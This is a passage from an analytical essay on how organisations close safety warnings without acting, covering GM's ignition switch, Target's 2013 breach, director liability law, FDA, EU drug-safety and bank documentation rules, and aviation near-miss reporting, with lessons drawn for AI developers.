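NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware. Thrusters had also failed on earlier uncrewed flights, and the inquiries into those failures had often stopped before establishing the cause. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let its desire for a second company that could carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions.

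Staff described hostile meetings about how to bring the crew home, and some said that managers dismissed views that did not support the outcome they wanted. A formal right to object is of limited use to people who expect objecting to achieve nothing.

Still, NASA sided with the doubters on the most important decision. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the astronauts back safely, but NASA was not confident enough in the thrusters to put them on board. Those who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe, as they should have had to in 1986. The safeguards seem to have worked better for this single decision, with two identifiable lives at stake, than for the earlier series of thruster faults, which NASA could accept one at a time.

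NASA was also slow to classify the flight as a mishap. It did not do so in 2024, and Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that choice. As with the foam strike of October 2002, managers who wanted the programme to continue helped decide the event's official severity.

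## General Motors and Target: warnings closed without action and who was held responsible

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while driving, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM engineers had known the switch was prone to slipping before it went into production in 2002, and engineers had closed their first inquiry in March 2005. They had put the fault in a category that made it look minor, much as NASA staff came to regard falling foam as a maintenance matter. Security staff at the American retailer Target reviewed alerts in late 2013, while thieves were breaking into its payment system, and decided the alerts could wait. Both companies later paid large sums, and shareholders of both tried to make the directors pay as well.

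### A safety defect classified as an inconvenience

GM's specification for the ignition switch required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key from Run to Accessory, the position that powers the radio with the engine off. That is roughly the force of a 150-gram weight hanging from the end of a 10-centimetre lever. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that early versions of the switch fell short. According to the statement of facts in GM's 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key to Accessory, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes and cut electricity to the module that fires the airbags.

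In November 2004, after complaints from customers and GM's own test drivers, engineers opened an inquiry into changing the design for new cars. They considered strengthening the switch, and hanging the key ring from a small hole in the key instead of a long slot, which would give a heavy ring less leverage. They closed the inquiry "with no action" in March 2005, after concluding that each fix would take too long, cost too much and only partly solve the problem, and that none represented "an acceptable business case".

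GM's board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Valukas said the engineers had weighed cost because they saw the fault as a matter of customer convenience. A suspected safety defect would have gone to GM's product investigators, then to a weekly review and, if it passed, to three vice presidents who decided on recalls. Once GM determined that a defect affected safety, it had five working days to tell the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A convenience problem had no such deadline, and anyone who wanted to fix it had to show that the fix was worth the money.

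GM treated the fault as a convenience problem and turned down the better key, even though it cost less than a dollar a car. Fitting it to all 2.59 million cars that GM eventually recalled (Bloomberg, 2015) would have cost under $2.6 million. But a business case for a convenience problem covers annoyed customers and warranty repairs, not deaths, so even a very cheap fix could look like poor value.

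The engineers had some grounds for their classification, because they believed a driver could still control a stalled car. NHTSA agreed at the time that stalling was not always a safety defect. According to Valukas's statement to the Senate, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), the engineers who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 also did not understand that the airbags would fail.

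However, people could see a danger without knowing about the airbags. During the first inquiry, the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager, who was not thinking of the airbags either, argued that suddenly losing power steering and brakes could be a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but colleagues did not accept this. In June 2005, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off, yet GM told the press that it did not consider this a safety issue. A writer for the Cleveland Plain Dealer thought it "pretty funny" that anyone could pretend it wasn't one.

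At least one manager seems to have doubted that the classification would survive outside scrutiny. GM's first notice to dealers, in February 2005, described the fault as a stall. GM replaced it with a formal bulletin later that year, and admitted to the Justice Department that a senior manager in product investigations had kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found it. The bulletin offered customers who complained a plastic insert for the key. About 430 customers had received one by 2014, or one for every 6,000 cars recalled.

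### Committees, missing minutes and the "GM nod"

Engineers took their proposals to two committees in March 2005. According to Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, one committee included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognise when a fault affected another system. This was the group best placed to consider the airbags. A presentation to it listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

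The switch went through so many committees that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable", Valukas wrote, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Minutes were rare, and some employees told the investigators that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers did not want them to. The investigators found that employees had passed this belief on to one another for years, but they found no order against taking notes.

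Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, described to Valukas a habit known as the "GM nod". According to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, everyone in a meeting nods at a proposed plan, leaves the room and does nothing. This is harder to detect than an open refusal because everyone present believes the group has decided to act. Unless the group assigns someone to carry out the plan and sets a date to check on it, the effect is the same as dismissing the warning. In May 2005, for instance, GM staff opened a second inquiry and decided to change the key, but Valukas told the House subcommittee that the committees "didn't do what they said they were going to do." GM did not change the key until the 2010 model year.

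Giving someone a title did not solve the problem either. A senior GM lawyer later asked a vice president to be the "champion" of the airbag inquiry, which the vice president took to mean helping the team get resources and remove obstacles, according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. Proposals to name a decision owner at AI developers could fail in the same way if they do not specify what the owner must decide.

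Having a single decision maker is not enough either. DeGiorgio alone approved the weak switch in 2002. In April 2006 he authorised a stronger one for new cars but kept the same part number, contrary to GM's normal practice. He was clearly responsible for both decisions, but the investigators who later needed to know about them did not learn of them until 2013.

### Why new evidence did not reopen the 2005 decision

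The first inquiry was one of six that GM's engineers opened over five years to consider changes to new cars. Other staff investigated cars already on the road.

| Date | What came up | What GM did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 to March 2005 | Engines shutting off while driving | Closed the inquiry with no action |
| May 2005 | A further complaint; GM was buying back affected Cobalts | Resolved to change the key, then dropped the plan |
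| Summer 2005 | A study of cars already on the road | Found no safety concern and sent dealers a bulletin |
| March 2007 | NHTSA mentioned airbags that had not fired in crashes | Gave an employee the job of tracking the crashes |
| 2011 | A pattern of airbag failures; a warning from outside lawyers about punitive damages | Continued investigating without urgency |
| Spring 2012 | Staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags | Kept the matter outside the normal recall process until late in 2013 or early 2014 |

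NHTSA's question in 2007 gave GM a good reason to revisit its earlier inquiries into stalling, which it had closed on the assumption that a stall was merely inconvenient. But the product investigators declined to pursue the question, and it went to an investigator who worked with the legal department. That investigator gathered information on the crashes for about two years, but was studying airbags rather than stalling. If the engineers had written in 2005 "Reopen if anyone is hurt in a car whose engine had shut off", someone would at least have had a reason to compare the airbag and stalling files.

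GM had a 2007 police report suggesting that the airbags in one crash had not fired because the ignition was off. The GM lawyers and engineers working on such cases did not learn of the report until 2014, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

Because the part number had not changed, investigators thought all the cars had the same switch, even though they saw far fewer airbag failures from the 2008 model year onward. DeGiorgio told them he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt took two switches apart and found the difference, but GM took another ten months to announce a recall.

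### Target's alerts during the 2013 card theft

Target's staff had days rather than years to reconsider. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based mainly on press and security-industry accounts, reconstructs the theft. The attackers first entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, using credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's checkout terminals with software that copied card details as customers paid.

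Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious activity on a server. On 30 November the attackers installed software to send out the stolen data, and a separate system made by FireEye issued urgent alerts that pointed to the same server. It issued more when the attackers updated their software on 2 and 3 December. The attackers first sent data out on 2 December, so a prompt response to the 30 November alerts could have stopped them before they took any.

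Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted it, and had removed most of the malicious software by 15 December. It announced on 19 December that the theft had exposed 40 million card accounts. On 10 January it said the thieves had also taken names, addresses and other personal information for up to 70 million customers. The often-quoted total of 110 million assumes that the two groups did not overlap.

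The Senate staff wrote that Target "appears to have failed to respond" to the warnings, which could mean that nobody read them. A Target spokeswoman said in March 2014 that the company's security team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. If so, the team dismissed the warnings, or at best decided to wait. Target did not publish the team's reasons. As with OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, outsiders know that reviewers judged a real warning not to be urgent, but they don't know what the reviewers thought it meant.

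The reviewers may have had a reasonable excuse for not acting on the first alert. It carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff acknowledge that it could have looked like a false positive if the system often raised alarms. This excuse weakens with each further alert, particularly as two different products had flagged the same server within days. Target had also not let FireEye delete suspicious software automatically. That choice is defensible for a company that fears disrupting its checkouts, but it meant the software would stay in place unless a person acted.

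John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told senators that the company was re-examining its judgments "with the benefit of hindsight and new information" (Advisen, *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach*, 2014). Target did not publish how many similar alerts the team received in those weeks or how many it closed correctly.

### What happened to the companies and their staff

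According to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014), GM dismissed 15 employees for misconduct or failure to act and disciplined five others. At the House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette complained that Valukas had not identified anyone in high leadership as responsible. Valukas replied that his job was to find the facts and that the board should judge whether employees had met their responsibilities.

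The investigation's independence was also open to question. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and says it had unrestricted access, but Valukas later represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". According to the subcommittee's chairman, the report found no apparent cover-up. The following year, GM admitted failing to disclose the defect to NHTSA and misleading consumers about it.

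In May 2014, GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty and less than 1% of its 2013 profit. In September 2015 it forfeited a further $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps to certain terms. The agreement required an independent monitor to review, for three years, how GM shared information from lawsuits with the people deciding on recalls, but the monitor could not second-guess individual recall decisions. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

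The charge of concealing the defect covered only the period from spring 2012, when staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags. Failing to report a safety defect was not itself a federal crime, so prosecutors needed evidence of deception, a requirement that resembles the distinction between honest error and concealment in a just culture. As a result, the 2005 decision that left the weak switch in production for another year brought no criminal penalty.

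GM set up a compensation fund and let Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who specialises in such programmes, decide who qualified. Victims and their families could get compensation without proving that any particular employee was to blame. The fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid about $595 million. GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths, counting crashes in which the switch may have stopped the front airbags from firing, while Feinberg applied broader criteria.

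At Target, the most visible consequences fell on people far senior to those who had reviewed the alerts. Beth Jacob, the chief information officer, resigned in March 2014, and Gregg Steinhafel, the chief executive, left in May. A failing expansion into Canada had also hurt his position. An influential adviser to shareholders recommended voting out seven of the ten directors, but shareholders re-elected all of them.

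Target agreed to pay $10 million to customers, up to $67 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, about $39 million to other banks, and $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. It put its total costs at $292 million and expected insurers to cover $90 million of that. The 2017 agreement with the states required Target to appoint an executive to run its security programme and advise the chief executive and the board. Like the GM monitor, this requirement was meant to get warnings to people with the power to act on them.

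### When directors are liable for ignoring a warning

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors on behalf of the company. Any damages go to the company, so the suits don't compensate victims. The law of the state where the company is incorporated normally governs these suits, and GM and Boeing are both incorporated in Delaware.

Delaware's rule on ignored warnings comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing important risks to the board. They can also be liable if they had such a system but consciously failed to oversee it, for example by learning of serious warning signs, or red flags, and deliberately doing nothing.

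For either claim, the shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. Before the shareholders can question anyone under oath, they must usually also allege specific facts suggesting that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members. The judge in the Caremark case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

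| Company | Governing law | Result | Records that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Delaware | Dismissed in 2015 | Evidence that the board had a system for reporting risks |
| Target | Minnesota | Dismissed in 2016 | The report of a committee that investigated the claims |
| Boeing | Delaware | Allowed to proceed in 2021, then settled | Board papers with little sign of regular attention to safety |

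The suit against GM's directors failed because the shareholders could not show that the directors had known about the switch. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) cites a report that the board never received the internal findings on the switch. The court held that GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and that the shareholders were really complaining that it should have been better. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2016.

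Under the GM ruling, directors benefit from being able to document a reporting system, but they may also benefit if the worst news never reaches them through it. A written warning in the board's papers would have helped the shareholders' case considerably.

Target's board gave a committee of two outsiders, a former Minnesota chief justice and a law professor, the power to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. After almost two years, they concluded that it should not. Target is a Minnesota corporation, and Minnesota courts accept such a conclusion if the committee was independent and investigated in good faith. The shareholders did not oppose dismissal. The federal judge therefore never ruled on whether the directors had ignored red flags. Under this approach, the record of the later investigation matters most, though investigators can do a better job if the people who closed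 the alerts wrote down their reasons.

The Boeing case arose from two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to pursue both kinds of Caremark claim against the directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it and that managers had no set procedure for reporting safety concerns to the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash, the directors treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

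Zurn had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the case settled before trial for $237.5 million, paid by insurers. The ruling therefore does not establish what Boeing's directors knew, but it shows that a board can face liability for having no proper way to learn of safety problems, as well as for ignoring those it learns about.

GM's board may have been similar. Its directors had rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality, according to a New York Times report summarised in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*. The results differed partly because Delaware's Supreme Court had ruled in the meantime, in a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream, that directors must try in good faith to monitor the safety risks most central to the business. A suit like the one against GM might do better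 today. In 2023 a Delaware court added that senior officers must report red flags in their own area upward, so managers between the engineers and the board have less freedom to withhold a warning.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations, so the same rules apply to their directors, though it is less certain what would count as a red flag. The successful claims have mostly involved signs of lawbreaking or threats to safety in closely regulated industries, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks. Evidence that a company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary business risk, but a test result suggesting that a model might be able to do so is a less obvious case.

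Boeing's shareholders built their case from company records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect before suing if they have a proper reason. They obtained more than 44,000 documents, and the court was willing to infer that safety discussions missing from them had not taken place. In 2025 Delaware limited such inspections mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. If a company lacks minutes, a court can still order it to hand over the nearest equivalent, which may be emails.

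GM's employees avoided taking notes because they believed notes were dangerous, and a written warning does help the other side in a lawsuit. But prosecutors could still reconstruct the 2005 decision from emails, the closed inquiries and the bulletin to dealers. Proper minutes might have helped the engineers who honestly misjudged the risk, and would have helped the manager who argued that the defect was a safety problem.

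## Rules that require a written reason for not acting

GM's employees could avoid taking notes at safety meetings, but federal rules require American medical device manufacturers to write down why they decide not to investigate a complaint about a product. The European Union has similar requirements for drug companies and regulators that decide a suspected side effect needs no further study. American banks often explain in writing why they did not report a suspicious customer, although their regulators said in October 2025 that no rule requires it.

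### Complaints about medical devices

When a medical device manufacturer receives a complaint, such as a hospital's report that an infusion pump stopped without warning, it has to review the complaint and decide whether to investigate. Until February 2026, section 820.198 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules required a manufacturer that did not investigate to record the reason and "the name of the individual responsible for the decision not to investigate", according to FindLaw's copy of the text.

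A manufacturer could not close every complaint with only a written reason. If a device might have failed to meet its specifications, as the pump might have, the manufacturer had to investigate unless it had already investigated a similar complaint. It also had to investigate any event serious enough to require a report to the FDA, such as a death. Reviewers therefore had the most discretion over the complaints least likely to involve a dangerous fault.

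*Complaint Files*, part of an archived FDA manual, recommends that reviewers know the product line thoroughly so that they can judge how serious a complaint is. FDA's guidance told inspectors to begin every inspection with the complaint system. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) lists a missing reason or name as a sign that a company may be breaking the rule. Another sign is a history of similar failures that nobody has investigated. Looking for such a history is probably the more useful check, because each closure can look reasonable by itself. NASA's six waivers for the booster joints all had reasons attached, and an inspector who read only one might have found little wrong.

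### What survived the 2026 change

On 2 February 2026, FDA replaced most of its old quality rules for medical device manufacturers with ISO 13485, an international standard, and added some requirements of its own. Manufacturers must still record a reason for not investigating a complaint. The current text, in eCFR's *Control of records*, lets a company rely on an earlier investigation of a similar complaint if it keeps "records documenting justification for not performing such investigation". FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that this section and clause 8.2.2 of the standard cover any complaint a company does not investigate. For instance, a company that could not get the information it needed must document its attempts to get it.

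FDA's own text no longer requires manufacturers to name the person who decided that a complaint needed no investigation, and FDA mentions only the reason for the decision when it explains clause 8.2.2. The new section does, however, require manufacturers to record the name of anyone who services a device.

FDA first proposed a stricter rule, which would have required a dated signature from everyone who approved a record. It dropped this requirement after commenters objected that it would apply to all records and go further than the old rule. FDA does expect each manufacturer to specify one group ultimately responsible for coordinating complaints. An inspector therefore knows which group to question, but the group may not know which of its members made a decision years earlier.

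Other FDA rules still require a name. Drug manufacturers must record the reason for not investigating a complaint and the person responsible, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations. FindLaw's *Complaint file* shows the same requirement for products made from human cells and tissue. The rule for dietary supplements, in eCFR's *What quality control operations are required for product complaints?*, requires quality-control staff to review and approve decisions about whether to investigate. That is a stronger safeguard than a name because reviewers can correct a mistake before the company closes the complaint.

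The change may make little difference to many device makers, because their software already logs who closed each complaint. But these logs do not show whether that person had the authority to decide otherwise.

The change also lets FDA inspectors read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules had exempted, as FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. Several commenters had warned that the exemption helped keep these reports complete and useful, presumably because people write more frankly when no inspector will read the result. FDA replied that regulators elsewhere already see such reports. That suggests companies still produce the reports when regulators can read them, but it doesn't show that the reports are as frank as they would be otherwise.

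### How the EU handles a suspected side effect

In drug regulation, a "signal" is information suggesting that a medicine may have an unknown effect, or that a known effect has changed, where the possibility is likely enough to justify checking. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out how companies and regulators should handle signals. EMA runs the process with national regulators and an expert body called the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee.

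| Step | Question | Who decides | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Do the reports suggest a new or changed risk? | The company, a national regulator or EMA | There is no signal to manage |
| Validation | Does the evidence justify further analysis? | Whoever found the signal | The signal becomes "non-validated", and the organisation keeps its reasons |
| Confirmation | Should the committee analyse it? | The committee member or national regulator responsible for the medicine, within 30 days | The signal becomes "non-confirmed", and the reasons go into an EU tracking system |
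| Assessment | Is there a new or changed risk? | The committee | The committee recommends no action beyond routine monitoring |

Suppose four patients report hearing loss after taking a new blood-pressure medicine, and EMA notices the reports in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. To validate the signal, reviewers check whether the leaflet already mentions hearing loss, whether the timing fits, and whether anyone recovered after stopping the medicine. If three of the patients were also taking an antibiotic known to damage hearing, the reviewers might reasonably decide not to validate the signal.

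If they validate the signal, it goes to the committee member responsible for the medicine, who can still decline to confirm it. The guideline gives examples of acceptable grounds: another procedure is already dealing with the matter, similar products already carry the warning, or an earlier review covered it and the new data add little. If the member confirms the signal, the committee decides how urgent it is. Manufacturers normally get two months to send more data, and the committee takes about two more to assess it. An ordinary signal can therefore take about five months, but a company that finds an urgent problem must tell regulators within three working days.

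### What the EU keeps about a closed signal

Every organisation involved should keep an audit trail that includes "analyses, decisions and rationale", and EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) repeats this advice. The audit trail should cover signals that reviewers decline to validate as well as those they pursue. EU law separately requires companies to keep records that let someone trace when and how they made each decision on a safety concern. Organisations must assign responsibility for these tasks, but the guideline does not ask an individual to sign each decision.

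The EU's wording for closed signals is also useful. EMA's guideline defines a non-validated signal as one for which the evidence was insufficient "at that point in time". It uses the same phrase for non-confirmed signals and for refuted ones, where a full review could not establish a causal link. Reviewers can therefore close the hearing-loss file by saying that they lack evidence so far, without having to say that the medicine is safe. If a fifth report arrives, their successors can reopen the file without showing that anyone made a mistake, which probably makes reopening easier for people who work alongside those who closed it.

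The guideline sets no date for revisiting a particular closed signal, but it recommends checking the database at least every six months, and more often for most medicines on a list for additional monitoring. The old reports stay in the database, so reviewers can count the fifth case of hearing loss together with the first four. According to EMA's *Signal management*, reviewers also use a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause to catch reports that statistical screening might rank too low.

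EU law also has something close to a trigger for reopening dismissed signals. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012), "special attention shall be paid to non-confirmed signals" when new signals about the same medicine follow. The later signal need not involve the same side effect, so a signal about dizziness could send reviewers back to the earlier one about hearing loss. A rule like this would have suited the case of OpenAI's package server, where each sighting looked like a different kind of problem. But the regulation does not define "special attention", and it applies only to signals that someone has already validated.

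Signals that a company closes at the validation step are much less visible to regulators. The periodic safety reports a company sends them include refuted signals but do not have to include non-validated ones. An auditor or inspector would have to check the company's own files to find out whether it had closed the hearing-loss signal too early.

Companies also no longer have to inform regulators at once when they validate a signal from EudraVigilance. The 2012 regulation required this, although from 2018 the EU applied the requirement only to a limited list of substances. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) removed it in August 2025. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), companies should instead handle these signals through their own process, report them periodically and update the product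 information where necessary. EMA scheduled a corresponding update of Module IX for the second quarter of 2026.

There is a good argument for sending regulators less. The 2017 guideline already warned companies not to overload the urgent channel with matters that could wait. But the change gives companies more control over when outsiders learn of a possible problem, so regulators depend more on companies keeping accurate files.

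### Banks and the decision not to file

A bank's software flags unusual transactions, and an analyst typically reviews each alert and closes it or opens an investigation. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, summarises the rules. Among other cases, a bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed it to evade reporting requirements. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

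Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and it is illegal to split up deposits to avoid the report. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash and the software raises an alert. The regulators say an amount close to $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. An analyst might close the alert with the note "Weekly takings, similar deposits since 2022, no sign of splitting." The note takes a minute or two to write, and a colleague could check it against the account.

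Regulators say there is "no requirement or expectation" under the relevant law that a bank document its decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN encouraged such notes in 2006 but never required them. If a bank chooses to write one, "a short, concise statement" will usually do, although the regulators accept that a complex investigation may call for more. OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, which about a dozen people debated, would presumably count as complex.

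The regulators say these answers do not change the law, so evidently many banks had been doing more than it required. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, Treasury under secretary Hurley acknowledged the industry's complaint that regulators expected an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to file.

In 2000, FinCEN suggested as a rule of thumb that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. FinCEN writes in another of the October answers that, over time, people came to read this as a requirement to review each customer separately after filing a report. The regulators have now said that banks need not do so. Those reviews concerned customers the bank had already reported, so they did not reopen the alerts it had closed, where any mistaken dismissals would be.

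### The cost of defensive documentation

Defensive documentation is paperwork people write mainly to protect themselves from criticism, rather than to help anyone understand or check a decision. Banks have an obvious reason to produce it. If a customer turns out to be a money launderer, an examiner who finds a two-line note may conclude that the bank was careless, but few examiners would criticise a bank for writing ten pages. Outcome bias strengthens this incentive, because even a sensible short note looks inadequate after the customer's arrest.

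Suppose a large bank closes 100,000 alerts a year without filing a report. Writing a two-minute note to explain each closure would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of two full-time employees. If each note took 30 minutes, the total would be 50,000 hours, or the work of about 28. If the longer notes led the bank to correct 20 wrong closures a year, each correction would take more than 2,300 extra hours. The extra employees could probably find more criminals by investigating alerts than by writing longer notes.

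Long notes can also make a decision harder to check. An analyst who lists every database search and pastes in standard paragraphs may hide the one fact that decided the case, such as the café's regular takings. A later reviewer then has to guess which part of the note mattered.

The Treasury said in FinCEN (2025) that it aimed to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and direct resources to the most significant threats. This is sensible, but the answers drew on feedback from banks, which have an interest in less paperwork, and contain no estimate of how much time the notes take. A bank may also want to keep a profitable customer. If it writes nothing when it decides not to report that customer, an examiner will struggle to tell whether it made an honest judgment or just wanted to keep the business.

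Requiring only a short note would avoid most of the burden and keep most of the benefit. An AI developer that adopted this rule for routine alerts would have to tell its reviewers that a short note is acceptable, and not fault them for its brevity when closing an alert turns out badly. Otherwise reviewers will write longer notes, as they did at the banks.

### How the rules compare

| | US medical devices | EU drug safety | US banks |
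|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | FDA's own text has required no name since February 2026; before that, it required the name of the person responsible | No individual has to sign; the organisation records who is responsible for each task | Nobody has to sign |
| What reason is required? | Why the company did not investigate | The rationale for each decision | None, though a bank may choose to write a short statement |
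| What reopens the file? | No fixed date; a further complaint needs its own review | No fixed date; new reports, or a later signal about the same medicine | No fixed date; whatever the bank's own monitoring picks up |
| Who inspects it? | FDA | National regulators, as well as the company's own auditors | Banking regulators |

None of these rules requires anyone to re-examine a closed file on a set date. Device makers and drug regulators mostly rely on new information to prompt them to reopen one. This works reasonably well when the information concerns the same product and arrives through the same channel, as with a second complaint about the pump. It would work less well at an AI developer, where a research team may notice one sign of a problem and a network security tool may detect another. The developer would need to file both signs under a shared detail, such as the model or server involved.

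### Whether a written reason changes the decision

Inspection results show that companies often handle complaints badly, even though the duty to handle them is long-standing. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, covers inspections from February to mid-April under FDA's new rule. Inadequate complaint handling was among the most common findings, behind problems with risk management and outsourcing. But this category can include anything from a missing written reason to a slow reply, and a company can fail an inspection over its records while making good decisions.

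The European figures are more encouraging. *Improving the Safety of Medicines in the European Union* reports that the committee issued 453 recommendations in the system's first six years, more than half of them for changes to product labels, so the process does lead to action. But these recommendations concern signals that reviewers passed on to the committee. They do not show how many non-validated signals deserved more attention, or whether having to give a reason made reviewers more careful.

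People may not change what they do even when their written reason for not acting later proves wrong. For example, NASA kept flying the space shuttle after O-ring damage exceeded the limit in its 1984 entry.

The FDA rewrote its rule mainly to match international practice, and the Treasury wanted banks to spend their time on more serious threats. Both aims are legitimate whether or not the old records had improved anyone's decisions.

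A direct test would be difficult because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose one closure in 1,000 is wrong, and having to write a reason halves the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 closures with written reasons and another 47,000 without. Someone would then have to reinvestigate all of them to find the mistakes. A large bank closes that many alerts in a year, but a developer that closes 951 a month, as in the earlier example, would need about eight years.

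The developer could learn much faster by planting alerts it knows are real. If reviewers wrongly closed 30% of these when they only had to click a button, and 20% when they had to write a reason, about 300 planted alerts in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The developer could use the same method to test whether a one-line reason works as well as a page-long one.

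## Near-miss reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Rules for closing a safety concern are useful only if someone has reported it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and reactor staff often know about dangerous events that no instrument recorded, but reporting one may mean admitting a mistake. Aviation and nuclear power have therefore spent decades encouraging people to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Both industries now collect a great many reports but have had more trouble acting on them.

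### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

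The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a confidential reporting system and asking NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised pilots would hesitate to confide in an agency that could punish them. The system opened in April 1976 and takes reports from anyone, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

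NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter for details. Staff remove everything that could identify the people involved. They return the strip bearing the reporter's name as a receipt, keep no copy, and eventually destroy the original report. NASA sorts every report into broad categories but analyses only some reports in full for its public database.

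The reporter's protection has two parts, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for information that would identify anyone, and not to use the reports to punish people. But it may learn about the same event in another way, for instance from radar. It can then still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

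- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

The receipt proves the last of these. Reports about crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached. Most air traffic controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.

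NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Over the system's lifetime, it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA sends each alert to an organisation that could fix the hazard, but cannot force the organisation to act. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" after an alert about confusing taxiway markings.

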